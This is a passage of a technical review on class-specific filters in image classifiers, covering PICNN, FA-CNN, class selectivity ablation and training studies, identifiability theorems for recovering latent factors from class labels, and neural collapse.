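Liang and colleagues sort earlier disentangling methods by what they rely on. Beta-VAE, its variants and InfoGAN add a term to the training objective, while capsule networks and the part detectors of Zhang and colleagues use special architectures. Other methods learn from interaction with an environment or from knowing which pictures belong together. Liang and colleagues place the gate in this last group, with class labels as its weak supervision.

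Every training picture has a class label, but the supervision is weak in the sense that no label specifies which filter should serve which class. Unlike InfoGAN, which has continuous codes as well as a categorical one, the gate assigns all the filters in its layer to classes and reserves none for factors that classes share.

Whether the result counts as disentangled therefore depends on what the filters within each class represent. The six plane filters might separately represent a plane's direction, size and colour, or they might all detect roughly the same thing. The experiments didn't test this, since the datasets had no labels for such factors and the paper reports none of the usual disentanglement scores. The strong correlations between filters for the same class make it less likely that each one represents a different factor.

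Liang and colleagues also present class-specific filters as more interpretable, but they didn't ask people to explain or predict what a filter does. Knowing that a filter serves planes helps predict when it will be active, but not what in the picture activates it. A filter that detected blue sky could score well for planes if few other classes appeared against the sky. The localization results suggest that such cases are less common with the gate, at least for the six animals, but even there the marked regions matched the cats' outlines only moderately well.

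## Later class-specific networks: PICNN and FA-CNN

With the Class-Specific Gate, the true label can reach the classifier during training. *PICNN*, which Wengang Guo and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2024, keeps the two-path design but prevents this. FA-CNN, from March 2026, needs no gate because a filter's position in the last layer determines its class.

### Sampling a mask

One path through PICNN uses all the filters in the last convolutional layer. The other uses only a cluster of filters that belongs to one class. A learned matrix $P$ holds the probability $p_{y,i}$ that filter $i$ belongs to the cluster of class $y$. For a given class, the network draws a 0 or a 1 for each filter,

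$$z_i \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}(p_{y,i}),$$

and multiplies the filter's activation map by the result. The gate can turn a filter down to half strength, whereas each draw in PICNN leaves a filter fully on or fully off.

The loss adds the cross-entropies of the two paths, giving the masked path twice the weight, and has no budget like the gate's. Training presumably switches filters off because blocking those that raise the scores of other classes makes the correct class more probable in the masked path.

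A random draw has no useful gradient, so Guo and colleagues rewrite it. They draw $\epsilon_i$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and set

$$z_i = p_{y,i} + \eta_i, \qquad \eta_i = \begin{cases} 1 - p_{y,i} & \text{if } p_{y,i} \ge \epsilon_i \\ -p_{y,i} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

This makes $z_i$ equal to 1 with probability $p_{y,i}$. Training treats $\eta_i$ as a constant, although it depends on $p_{y,i}$, so the gradient passes from $z_i$ to $p_{y,i}$ unchanged.

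The trick amounts to the straight-through estimator, which *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013) calls "clearly a biased estimator". For example, suppose the loss is $(1-z)^2$, which is 0 when a filter is on and 1 when it is off. The average loss is $1-p$, so its true slope is −1. The trick gives a slope of 0 when the filter is on and −2 when it is off, which averages −0.2 at $p = 0.9$, so the sign is right but the size is wrong. Guo and colleagues rejected the Gumbel-Softmax approximation because it is biased, but their own method is also biased.

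### Label leakage

If the true label determines which row of $P$ is used, the masked path can classify pictures correctly without any information from them. Suppose a network has three filters that output 1 for every picture, and the mask keeps filter 1 for cats, filter 2 for dogs and filter 3 for buses. The classifier receives (1, 0, 0) for every cat and (0, 1, 0) for every dog, so it can identify every class from the position of the 1. When Guo and colleagues used the true label to select the row, the loss on the masked path quickly fell to zero.

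Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, studied the same problem in methods that explain a prediction by highlighting parts of the input. They called it label leakage and proved that parts chosen using the true label can predict that label better than the whole input does. In their example, a hospital's discharge summary implies a 55% chance of readmission, but removing the word "denies" from "denies chest pain" might make the chance appear to be 80%. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) adds that the shape of a mask alone can leak the label, since a classifier can learn to infer the class from which pixels are missing.

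PICNN therefore chooses the row with a pseudo-label drawn from the class probabilities that the unmasked path predicts. If that path gives a picture an 88% chance of being a cat, the network uses the cat row in 88% of draws. The three constant filters no longer help, because on the unmasked path they give (1, 1, 1) for every picture, so the pseudo-label has no connection with the true label. More generally, the mask now depends only on the picture and on chance, so it can't add information about the true label beyond what the picture contains. As the network improves, the pseudo-label matches the true label more often.

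However, Jethani and colleagues also proved that parts chosen with the predicted label can make the prediction look more certain than it is. In PICNN, the mask can carry the unmasked path's prediction to the classifier, so the masked path may repeat that prediction even if the remaining filters hold little evidence for it.

### How far leakage affects the gate

The three constant filters would also satisfy the constraints of the Class-Specific Gate and bring the gated loss close to zero. The standard epochs rule out this case, because the same filters must also classify pictures without the gate. But leakage may still lower the gated loss without making the filters more specific, which would weaken the pressure to specialise. Leakage also weakens the definition of ideally class-specific filters, because a network could meet it partly by using the gate's information about the correct class.

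Most of the evidence that Liang and colleagues give for specialisation doesn't have this weakness. They didn't choose filters by each picture's label when they measured test accuracy and the mutual information score (MIS), or when they removed the plane filters. Guo and colleagues demonstrated the collapse in their own network, not in the network with the gate.

### Two masking tests

Besides ordinary accuracy and MIS, Guo and colleagues report two masking tests. One measures accuracy when the classifier receives only the filters in a picture's class cluster, and the other measures accuracy when only that cluster is blocked. If the filters are class-specific, accuracy should be high in the first test and low in the second. The table gives the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

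| Training | Accuracy, all filters | Only the class's filters | Without the class's filters | MIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.952 | 0.588 | 0.950 | 0.191 |
| Class-Specific Gate | 0.830 | 0.505 | 0.659 | 0.132 |
| PICNN | 0.951 | 0.948 | 0.333 | 0.243 |

PICNN reached about three-quarters of the maximum MIS for ten classes with almost no loss of accuracy. If the prediction also chose the cluster during testing, its score of 0.948 may mostly show that the two paths agree. The more informative score is 0.333, the accuracy with a class's cluster blocked. This was a sharp drop, but the remaining filters still did better than guessing, which would score 0.1. Across six architectures, accuracy after blocking ranged from 0.19 to 0.46 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.35 to 0.87 on the six animals of PASCAL VOC, so in some networks most of the information about a class remained outside its cluster.

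The standard network has no clusters, so Guo and colleagues assigned its filters at random. This is a weak baseline, because a network can usually do without a few random filters. A fairer comparison would use the filters that each class activates most, as Liang and colleagues did in their removal test.

MIS and the masking tests can also give conflicting results. With Gumbel-Softmax in place of Bernoulli sampling, MIS was almost the same (0.240), but accuracy without the class's filters rose from 0.333 to 0.910. The filters carried about as much information about the classes, but the network hardly depended on the filters assigned to each class. With the VGG-11 architecture on STL-10, another set of photographs in ten classes, PICNN cut accuracy without the class's filters from 0.697 to 0.316, while MIS fell slightly, from 0.142 to 0.131.

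### Why the gate did so much worse

The result for the gate contradicts the one that Liang and colleagues published for the same dataset. The two groups used different set-ups:

| | Liang and colleagues | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | ResNet-20 | ResNet-18 |
| Filters in the last convolutional layer | 64 | 128 |
| Starting weights | random | from ImageNet |
| Optimiser | SGD with momentum | Adam |
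| Initial learning rate | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Pictures per batch | 256 | 128 |
| Accuracy, standard and gate | 0.917 and 0.919 | 0.952 and 0.830 |
| MIS, standard and gate | 0.112 and 0.160 | 0.191 and 0.132 |

No experiment changes these settings one at a time, so the cause is unknown. Network size alone probably does not explain it, because Liang and colleagues wrote that larger ResNets on CIFAR-10 also supported their conclusions, though they gave no figures. ImageNet weights and Adam do not always cause trouble either, since Liang and colleagues used both on PASCAL VOC and still raised MIS. However, they used a much higher learning rate there for gated epochs than for standard ones. If Guo and colleagues used a single rate for both, the gate may have trained poorly. Guo and colleagues also had more reason to tune their own method than a competitor's.

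A loss of 12 percentage points looks more like the result of failed training than of class-specific filters, since the gate lost only 0.1 points on PASCAL VOC and 0.7 on STL-10 in the same comparison. But the gate's MIS was below the standard network's on all three datasets, so the reversal isn't limited to one bad run. At the least, the gate doesn't transfer easily to a new set-up.

The two baselines also show how much MIS depends on the network. The standard ResNet-18 scored 0.191 without any class-specific training, higher than the gated ResNet-20's 0.160.

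### The cost of more classes

With more classes, PICNN loses accuracy too. These results are again for ResNet-18:

| Dataset | Classes | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, PICNN | MIS, standard | MIS, PICNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.755 | 0.724 | 0.020 | 0.026 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 0.619 | 0.555 | 0.010 | 0.017 |

The MIS values are small because the maximum is only about 0.056 nats for 100 equally common classes and 0.031 nats for 200. PICNN reaches about 46% and 54% of these maximums, well below its 75% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell to 0.131 and 0.082 without the class's filters, so the networks had come to depend on their clusters.

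Guo and colleagues describe PICNN's accuracy as higher than or comparable to that of standard networks, which is hard to reconcile with a loss of 6.4 points on TinyImageNet. Perhaps many of the 200 classes are similar and would benefit from shared features. The pseudo-labels may also contribute to the loss, because the network is right only slightly more than half the time and so will often train its masked path with the wrong row.

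### FA-CNN: a class for every channel

Farvardin and Chapman argue that learning the assignment, as the gate does, makes it harder for training to converge. Their Feature-Align CNN (FA-CNN) fixes the assignment in advance. With $C$ classes and $R$ activation maps per class, the last layer has $CR$ maps. The first $R$ belong to the first class, the next $R$ to the second, and so on. The score for a class is the average of all the values in its group of maps. Dividing each score by the sum of all the scores gives the prediction.

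This output layer has no weights to learn. A map can raise only the score of its own class, so training discourages it from responding to other classes. The assignment can't leak labels, because the network processes all pictures the same way, in both training and testing. The idea resembles *Network In Network* (Lin, Chen and Yan, 2013), which used one map per class and averaged each map to get that class's score. On CIFAR-10, that design had an error of 10.41%, compared with 10.88% for the best version with an ordinary learned output layer.

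FA-CNN also tries to keep each channel's meaning stable from layer to layer. Layer $L$ computes

$$X_L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\big(1 - \tfrac{1}{L}\big)X_{L-1} + \tfrac{1}{L}\tanh F(X_{L-1})\Big),$$

where $F$ is the layer's convolutional block and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Since tanh stays between −1 and 1, no layer can overwrite what came before it. Farvardin and Chapman proved that, after suitable rescaling, no value changes by more than 1/24 between neighbouring layers of their 24-layer network. However, 24 such steps cover the whole range of possible values, so the theorem makes change gradual but doesn't guarantee that an early channel already represents its final class. In a photograph of a stork, the early maps for "stork" responded to the grass in the background, and they closely matched the network's final evidence only from about layer 12.

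### Why the maps equal Grad-CAM maps

Grad-CAM is a common method for showing which regions of a picture support a class. *Grad-CAM* (2016) defines it in two steps. Let $A_k$ be activation map $k$, $Z$ its number of positions and $Y^c$ the score of class $c$. The method averages the gradient of the score over the map to get a weight, and then adds up the weighted maps:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial Y^c}{\partial A_k(i,j)}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A_k\Big)$$

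In FA-CNN the score is a plain average over the class's group,

$$Y^c = \frac{1}{RZ}\sum_{k \in \text{group } c}\;\sum_{i,j} A_k(i,j),$$

so the gradient is $1/(RZ)$ everywhere in the group's maps and zero in all the others. The weights $\alpha_k^c$ take the same values. The maps contain no negative numbers, so ReLU changes nothing, and

$$L^c = \frac{1}{Z}\cdot\frac{1}{R}\sum_{k \in \text{group } c} A_k.$$

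The Grad-CAM map is therefore the average of the group's maps, up to the constant $1/Z$. Farvardin and Chapman omit this constant, and scaling the map for display removes it anyway. *Grad-CAM* had already proved the general version, for any network that averages its last maps and combines the averages with learned weights. FA-CNN is the special case in which the weights are fixed.

This is useful because a single pass through the network gives the maps for every class without computing gradients. But the theorem is about the average of a group of filters. It doesn't prove that any single filter in the group has a clear meaning, or that Grad-CAM gives a good explanation.

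### Accuracy and pixel removal

Farvardin and Chapman trained FA-CNN from random weights using SGD without momentum or weight decay. The table compares it with a version that has a learned linear output layer, and with ResNet-18 trained both the same way and with a standard recipe. ImageNet-100 is a random selection of 100 ImageNet classes.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
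| FA-CNN | 93.13% | 77.03% | 81.78% |
| FA-CNN, linear output layer | 93.80% | 75.32% | 77.50% |
| ResNet-18, simple training | 93.57% | 73.96% | 77.74% |
| ResNet-18, standard recipe | 94.89% | 77.31% | 83.44% |

With 100 classes, fixing the groups improved accuracy over the linear layer, whereas PICNN's learned clusters reduced it. So class-specific structure doesn't have to reduce accuracy more as classes are added, at least up to 100. However, ResNet-18 trained with the standard recipe was more accurate on all three datasets. Farvardin and Chapman tested accuracy and map quality but not MIS or the effect of masking a group, so it isn't clear how strictly each group responds to its own class.

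The FA-CNN paper tested its maps by removing growing shares of each ImageNet-100 picture's pixels and measuring accuracy. It says the most important pixels were removed first, but it counts high remaining accuracy as success, which makes sense only if the least important pixels go first. On that reading, FA-CNN's maps did better than random removal throughout. RISE and K-Occlusion, two slower methods that hide many parts of a picture and record the effect on the score, did better than FA-CNN when up to 20% of the pixels were gone. FA-CNN was about level with them at 40–60% and ahead of K-Occlusion beyond that.

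Removing a few pixels based on the RISE and K-Occlusion maps raised accuracy above its level for the whole image. Farvardin and Chapman suggest that this is because these methods also identify evidence against a class, such as a trash can next to a shipping crate, while FA-CNN's maps show only evidence for it. However, if the maps were selected using the true label, label leakage would produce the same rise, because choosing to hide the trash can rather than the crate requires already knowing that the answer is "crate".

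## Training networks for and against class selectivity

The gate, PICNN and FA-CNN are all based on the assumption that filters devoted to single classes are worth having. To test whether a classifier actually needs such filters, some researchers have removed class-specific units from trained networks, and others have changed how class-specific the units became during training.

### Removing selective units

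Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how specific a unit is with an index adapted from neuroscience. For each class, one averages the unit's activation over all pictures of that class (and, for a filter, over the whole activation map). Let $\mu_{max}$ be the highest of these averages and $\mu_{-max}$ the mean activation across all the other classes. The class selectivity index is

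$$SI = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

The class selectivity index is 0 if the unit's average activation is the same for every class and 1 if the unit is active for only one class. Suppose a filter's average activation is 6 for cats, 3 for dogs and 1 for buses. Then $\mu_{max}$ is 6, $\mu_{-max}$ is 2, and the index is (6 − 2)/(6 + 2), or 0.5.

The selectivity index and the mutual information score (MIS) can give conflicting results. With ten equally common classes, a filter that is on for everything except planes has the highest possible MIS but an index of only 0.06. The index also depends on the number of classes. A filter that responds equally to two classes and to nothing else has an index of 0.33 with three classes, 0.80 with ten and 0.99 with 200, so with many classes the index hardly distinguishes it from a filter that responds to only one class.

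Morcos and colleagues studied a small network for handwritten digits, a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They set one unit at a time to zero (ablation) and compared the resulting damage with the unit's selectivity. In the digit network, damage and selectivity were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective filters tended to do less harm. This correlation came mostly from the early layers and was absent in later ones. They concluded that selective units might even be harmful, and that studying a network through such units might be misleading.

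*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) repeated the experiment but measured accuracy on each class separately. One unit in an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Removing a unit for waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

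The two studies are compatible. When every class has the same number of test pictures, overall accuracy is the average of the class accuracies, so losing 50 points in one of 365 classes lowers it by only 0.14 points, and small gains in other classes can offset even that. Zhou and colleagues also found that removing selective units tended to reduce overall accuracy less than removing other units, but to reduce accuracy more in the worst-hit class.

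Each class had only 200 test pictures, so picking the worst-hit of 365 classes will turn up some large drops by chance. To control for this, Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer at random, as in the Network Dissection experiment, and removed one rotated direction at a time. The worst-hit classes lost less than they did when single units were removed, so the specialisation belongs to the units. But selectivity was only a moderate guide to which class a unit mattered for most. A classifier that used each unit's selectivity for all the classes predicted that class correctly 38% of the time, which is far better than chance.

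*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) also reports that removing 10% or 25% of the filters in a layer of VGG-19 hurt some classes much more than others and improved a few. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) reports that removing 26 neurons shared by classical music and jazz from an audio model did more harm than removing random neurons, but improved recognition of country and pop.

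Whatever controls are used, ablating a unit after training doesn't show whether the network could have learned equally well without it, because the rest of the network was trained with that unit in place. If several units hold the same information, removing any one of them may have no effect, even if the information is important.

### One number that controls selectivity

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, got round this by changing selectivity during training. The index is differentiable, so they could add it to the loss:

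$$L = \mathrm{CE} - \alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

CE is the cross-entropy, and $\mu_{SI}$ is the average selectivity index, taken first over the units in each layer and then over the layers, so that wide layers don't dominate. A positive $\alpha$ rewards selectivity and a negative one penalises it. The term leaves out the output layer, which must be selective in any classifier. Leavitt and Morcos trained 20 networks with different random seeds at each setting.

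For ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, penalizing selectivity with $\alpha = -1$ lowered the average index from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. At $\alpha = -3$, the index fell to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as without the penalty. The penalty began to reduce accuracy only when the index fell below about 0.10.

Reducing class selectivity did not improve ResNet-20's accuracy on CIFAR-10, but a 2.5-fold reduction did not hurt it either, and a roughly 20-fold reduction lowered it by only about two percentage points. A VGG-16 network lost half a percentage point of accuracy when its selectivity fell to a fifth of its original level.

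Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in all three networks. The drop was significant even at the weakest setting tested, and ResNet-18 fell to about 25% accuracy at $\alpha = 5$. In ResNet-20, the reward also left some units permanently inactive. These inactive units do not seem to explain the drop, because switching to an activation function that kept every unit active did not restore accuracy.

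A network could also avoid the penalty by rotating its class information away from single units. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched each layer for the rotation with the highest selectivity. This maximum also fell under stronger penalties, so the penalty does more than rotate the class information. In the last two convolutional layers, where class-specific methods work, the maximum barely changed, so much of the class information there seems to have remained available along other directions.

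I don't think the two-point gain proves that selectivity itself was lowering the network's accuracy, since an extra penalty can improve accuracy in other ways, such as by reducing overfitting.

### Damaged pictures and deliberate attacks

Selectivity affects accuracy on damaged pictures as well as clean ones. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) tested the same kinds of network on pictures with ordinary damage, such as noise or blur, in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*. For ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, reducing selectivity raised average accuracy on these pictures from 13.5% to 17%, with gains for all 15 types of damage.

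By contrast, the more selective networks held up better against deliberate attacks that used the network's gradients to find the most harmful small change to the input. Their outputs changed less in response to small input changes. Training on attacked pictures in turn made units more selective, while a training method that protects against ordinary damage made them less selective.

This fits the gated network's greater resistance to attack, although Liang and colleagues measured that with attacks that don't use gradients. Class-specific filters may therefore make a network somewhat more robust to adversarial attacks but less robust to image degradation such as fog.

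### Selectivity in the first epochs

It is odd that networks learn so much class selectivity if they can do with less. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) tracked selectivity in four successive modules of ResNet-50 as it trained on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply in all four during the first epoch. Over the next few epochs, it fell back in the first three modules but stayed high in the last.

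They then penalised selectivity in only the first three modules, with a strong penalty of $\alpha = -20$. Networks penalised from the start learned much worse and did not recover while the penalty stayed on. Starting the penalty after one to five epochs had little effect on learning. With a mild penalty of $\alpha = -1$, the starting time hardly mattered, which may be why the 2020 experiments found no such harm.

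The ablation results were similar but weaker. In the early and middle layers, removing selective units did more damage in the first epochs than later, though the trend was unclear in the second module. Even in those first epochs, removing random units was worse. In the last module, removing selective units was worse than removing random ones throughout training.

Ranadive and colleagues suspect that selective units begin as a crude shortcut. Early in training, the representations in different layers are very similar, so late layers may be able to pass on class information from early ones almost unchanged. They think the network later finds better solutions, and the selective units in its early layers are left over from the shortcut. They didn't test this explanation directly, but they found that extra selectivity in the first epochs made learning worse.

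### Why the gate appears to cost less

Liang and colleagues reported little or no loss of accuracy from class-specific filters, whereas Leavitt and Morcos lost accuracy whenever they raised selectivity. The methods differ in what they constrain:

| Method | Layers | Classes | Can classes share a filter? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leavitt and Morcos, rewarding selectivity | all convolutional layers, or only the first or last three | 10 and 200 | yes, but sharing lowers the index | falls even at the weakest setting |
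| Liang and colleagues | last convolutional layer | 6, 10 and 1,000 | yes | about level with 6 or 10 classes, lower with 1,000 |
| *PICNN* | one late layer | 6, 10, 100 and 200 | each class is meant to have its own cluster | mostly level with 6 or 10 classes, lower with 100 or 200 |

Because selectivity is least useful in early layers, the number of layers explains part of the difference, but not all of it. When Leavitt and Morcos rewarded selectivity in only the last three layers, accuracy still fell immediately in both ResNets. Penalising it there raised ResNet-18's accuracy by less than half a point at best and lowered ResNet-20's, so some of the selectivity learned in late layers does seem to be necessary.

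The closest comparison is ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, which both groups trained for 200 epochs with the same batch size and initial learning rate. The gate acts on one layer instead of three. It also constrains the network less, since it tolerates responses to other classes and applies in only a third of the epochs. The gate's result is a single figure, while the other group used 20 seeds per setting, which can reveal a loss of accuracy too small to see in one run. Neither group reported the other's measure of selectivity, so the gate may have raised selectivity less. For ten classes, the evidence supports the claim that class-specific filters in the last layer needn't reduce accuracy much, but not that they have no effect on it.

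The two lines of work agree when there are 200 classes. *PICNN* used the same architecture and dataset as Leavitt and Morcos, ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, and lost 6.4 points of accuracy. A shortage of filters probably isn't the reason if the network kept PICNN's default of 12.8 filters per class. It is more likely that separate clusters keep similar classes from sharing features, though FA-CNN's results with 100 classes suggest that such a loss isn't inevitable.

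### Accuracy, explanation and readability

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) separates the finding that networks have selective units from the question of whether those units help with the task. For accuracy, early and middle layers need some selectivity at the start of training and little afterwards, while the last layers benefit from roughly the amount they learn without intervention.

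The training experiments show that a network can learn to classify without much selectivity. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) argues from them that selectivity in single neurons may be a "red herring" for understanding networks. This goes too far, because a network that did learn selective units may still rely on them, as the network with the bed unit did to recognise bedrooms.

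The better objection is that a unit's activity needn't match its effect. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) compares the two in a vision transformer. In late layers, the features that were most active for a class tended to work against the correct decision, which other components drove. A unit with a high selectivity index is therefore worth ablating, because the index alone doesn't show its effect. Class-specific training can make activity match effect more closely, as it did for the gated network's plane filters.

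None of these experiments tested whether selectivity helps people interpret a network, and the selectivity index can't show this either. Leavitt and Morcos point out that a unit that responded only to ten pictures of cats would score a perfect 1, but anyone who labelled it "cat" would wrongly expect it to respond to every other picture of a cat.

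## What class labels reveal about other factors

Class labels can help recover factors they don't encode, such as position and size, if those factors vary differently from class to class. For example, buses may fill more of the frame than cats do. Two theorems formalize this, one for a generative model that receives the labels and one for an ordinary classifier. The second theorem seems to conflict with the finding that well-trained classifiers erase the differences between pictures of the same class.

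### Factors that are independent within each class

Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, built a VAE that comes with a guarantee, the identifiable VAE or iVAE. Its latent variables need not be independent over the whole dataset. They only have to be independent once one knows an extra variable $u$, such as the class:

$$p(z \mid u) = \prod_i p(z_i \mid u)$$

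The dot example from the impossibility theorem shows why class labels help. The dot's position $z_1$ and size $z_2$ were Gaussian with equal variances, so a 45-degree rotation of the code was undetectable. Suppose that in one class the position has a variance of 4 and the size a variance of 1. Within that class, the rotated variables have a covariance of $(4-1)/2 = 1.5$, so they violate the model's assumption that the variables are independent within each class.

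If the classes differ only in average position and size, and both variances are 1, the covariance is zero in every class. The rotated code, with its averages rotated too, then fits as well as the original. Khemakhem and colleagues proved that this exception is unavoidable. When Gaussian factors change only in their means, the labels determine the code only up to a linear mixture.

Ruling out nonlinear mixtures takes more classes. If $k$ parameters of each factor's distribution depend on the class, the theorem asks for at least $nk + 1$ classes to identify $n$ factors, and those classes must differ in sufficiently varied ways. For Gaussians whose mean and variance both change, $k$ is 2, so two factors need five classes, and the ten digits of MNIST could identify four factors at most. The function from factors to pictures must also be smooth and one-to-one. The data then determine each factor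 up to order and a reversible rescaling. (The published paper extended this to discrete observations, but the researchers found an error in that proof and withdrew the claim.)

Training resembles that of an ordinary VAE, except that the encoder receives the label as well as the picture and the prior depends on the label:

$$\log p(x \mid u) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x,u)}\big[\log p(x \mid z)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid x,u)\,\|\,p(z \mid u)\big)$$

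In the main test, a random network mixed five artificial signals whose distributions differed across 40 time segments. With the segment number as $u$, the recovered signals had an average correlation above 0.95 with the true ones. A plain VAE, beta-VAE and beta-TCVAE all failed to recover the signals, as expected, since they had no access to the segment numbers. The data were constructed to meet the theorem's conditions, so the test is little evidence of how well the method works on photographs.

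Khemakhem and colleagues also compared the iVAE with an older method that trains a classifier to recognise the segment and uses its features as the recovered signals. The two methods did about equally well on most data. The researchers then altered the data so that one observed variable was enough to identify the segment. The classifier became highly accurate without separating the signals, while the iVAE still recovered them because it has to model all the data.

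### What an ordinary classifier can recover

That failure makes the second theorem surprising. Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process*, proved that standard classification can recover factors that nobody labelled. (Reizinger also led the work on the VAE's hidden preference for perpendicular effects.) The theorem assumes the following about the data and the network:

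- The factors of a picture form a point $z$ on a unit sphere in $d$ dimensions.
- All classes are equally common. Each has a centre $v_c$ on the sphere, and its pictures scatter around that centre with density $p(z \mid c) \propto e^{\kappa\, v_c \cdot z}$. This is a von Mises-Fisher distribution, roughly a round bell curve on a sphere. A higher $\kappa$ means a tighter cluster, and $\kappa$ is the same for every class.
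- The differences between the centres span all $d$ dimensions, which takes at least $d + 1$ classes.
- A continuous one-to-one function $g$ turns $z$ into a picture.
- The encoder $f$ outputs $d$ numbers, and together with a linear classifier it reaches the lowest possible cross-entropy on the whole distribution of pictures.

The features $f(g(z))$ are then a linear function of $z$. The proof starts from the fact that cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted class probabilities equal the true ones. Taking the logarithm of the odds between any two classes $a$ and $b$ on both sides gives

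$$\beta\,(w_a - w_b)\cdot f(g(z)) = \kappa\,(v_a - v_b)\cdot z$$

where $w_a$ and $w_b$ are the classifier's weights for the two classes and $\beta$ is a learned scale. The right-hand side is a weighted sum of the factors. The odds between two classes therefore measure where the picture lies along the line from one centre to the other. With enough classes, such measurements cover every direction, and this forces the features as a whole to be linear in $z$.

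The network recovers a factor because the factor changes the odds between classes. If the dot's position has the same distribution in every class, all the class centres have the same coordinate in that direction, so their differences don't span it and the theorem doesn't apply. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) states more generally that the part of the latent space that affects the class probabilities is recovered linearly, while the remaining dimensions may be arbitrary.

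### Why a linear map is not enough

The mixed code for the four pictures is a linear map of the separate code, but neither of its units represents a single factor. A classifier could therefore satisfy the theorem exactly without having a unit that represents position.

More labelled pictures wouldn't fix this. The clusters in the theorem are round and equally wide, and the classes differ only in their centres. This is very close to the exception in the iVAE's theorem. Reizinger and colleagues accept that nothing stronger than linear recovery is possible under their model.

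The theorem gives no reason to expect linear ICA to work on the trained features, though it may work on real ones. ICA assumes independent factors, but the coordinates of a point on the unit sphere aren't independent, because their squares must add up to 1. And if the class centres are spread evenly over the sphere, no set of axes stands out.

### Tests of the cross-entropy theorem

A linear map from the network's features explained 99.8% of the variance in the true factors on synthetic data that matched the assumptions, with five latent dimensions and 100 classes. This fell to 97.2% with ten dimensions and 82.1% with twenty. Replacing the von Mises-Fisher distribution with a Gaussian made almost no difference (99.6%), but a Laplace distribution lowered the result to 85.4%.

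Tightening the classes by raising $\kappa$ from 10 to 50 caused the largest drop, cutting the variance explained to 65.5%. The researchers suggest that the cause is too much overlap between samples of the same class. Another possible reason is that tight clusters make the class almost certain, so a network can get close to the lowest loss without matching the exact odds. That would be the same weakness as in the classifier that needed only one variable.

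The researchers then trained networks to predict object category on the standard disentanglement datasets, and used a linear decoder to predict other factors from the trained networks. The table gives correlations between predicted and true values for some of these factors.

| Dataset | Factor | Raw pixels | Fully connected network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | horizontal position | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
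| dSprites | scale | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| 3DShapes | object size | 0.21 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Rendered cars | elevation | 0.15 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Photographed toys | elevation | 0.15 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Real robot arm | horizontal position | 0.14 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Real robot arm | vertical position | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.71 |

The theorem can't explain these figures, which are impressive for networks trained only on category labels. dSprites shows every shape equally often at every position and scale, so position and scale don't affect the odds between shapes and are among the dimensions the theorem leaves open. dSprites also has only three classes, enough for at most two latent dimensions. Presumably the networks kept this information because training didn't force them to discard it. The table has no untrained network for comparison, and random convolutional features might already make position easy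 to decode.

For photographs, the researchers used ImageNet-X, in which people marked pictures for properties such as unusual brightness, pose or texture. A linear decoder on the features of a ResNet-50 or a vision transformer predicted most of these properties significantly better than chance. Some, including brightness, could also be decoded from raw pixels or an untrained network. The researchers acknowledge that these properties are probably not the true factors behind the photographs. The assumptions seem hard to check directly, because that would require knowing the true factors. Nelson and colleagues make this objection to a similar condition in the theory of contrastive learning.

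### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, found something that looks like the opposite of factor recovery. They trained three kinds of network on seven image datasets and kept going long after the networks classified practically every training picture correctly. Four things happened to the last-layer features, the numbers that enter the final linear classifier:

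1. The features of each class shrank towards their mean $\mu_c$, so the covariance within classes approached zero, $\Sigma_W \to 0$.
2. Measured from the overall mean $\mu_G$, the class means became equally long and spread as far apart as possible. With $C$ classes, the cosine of the angle between any two approached $-1/(C-1)$, which is 120 degrees for three classes and about 96 degrees for ten.
3. The classifier's weight vectors lined up with the class means.
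4. The classifier's decision came down to choosing the class with the nearest mean.

If the first process ran to completion, "cat, left" and "cat, right" would have identical features, and no decoder could distinguish them. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) draws this conclusion, describing a classifier as mapping each class to a single code word and losing most of the information needed for tasks such as completing or generating images.

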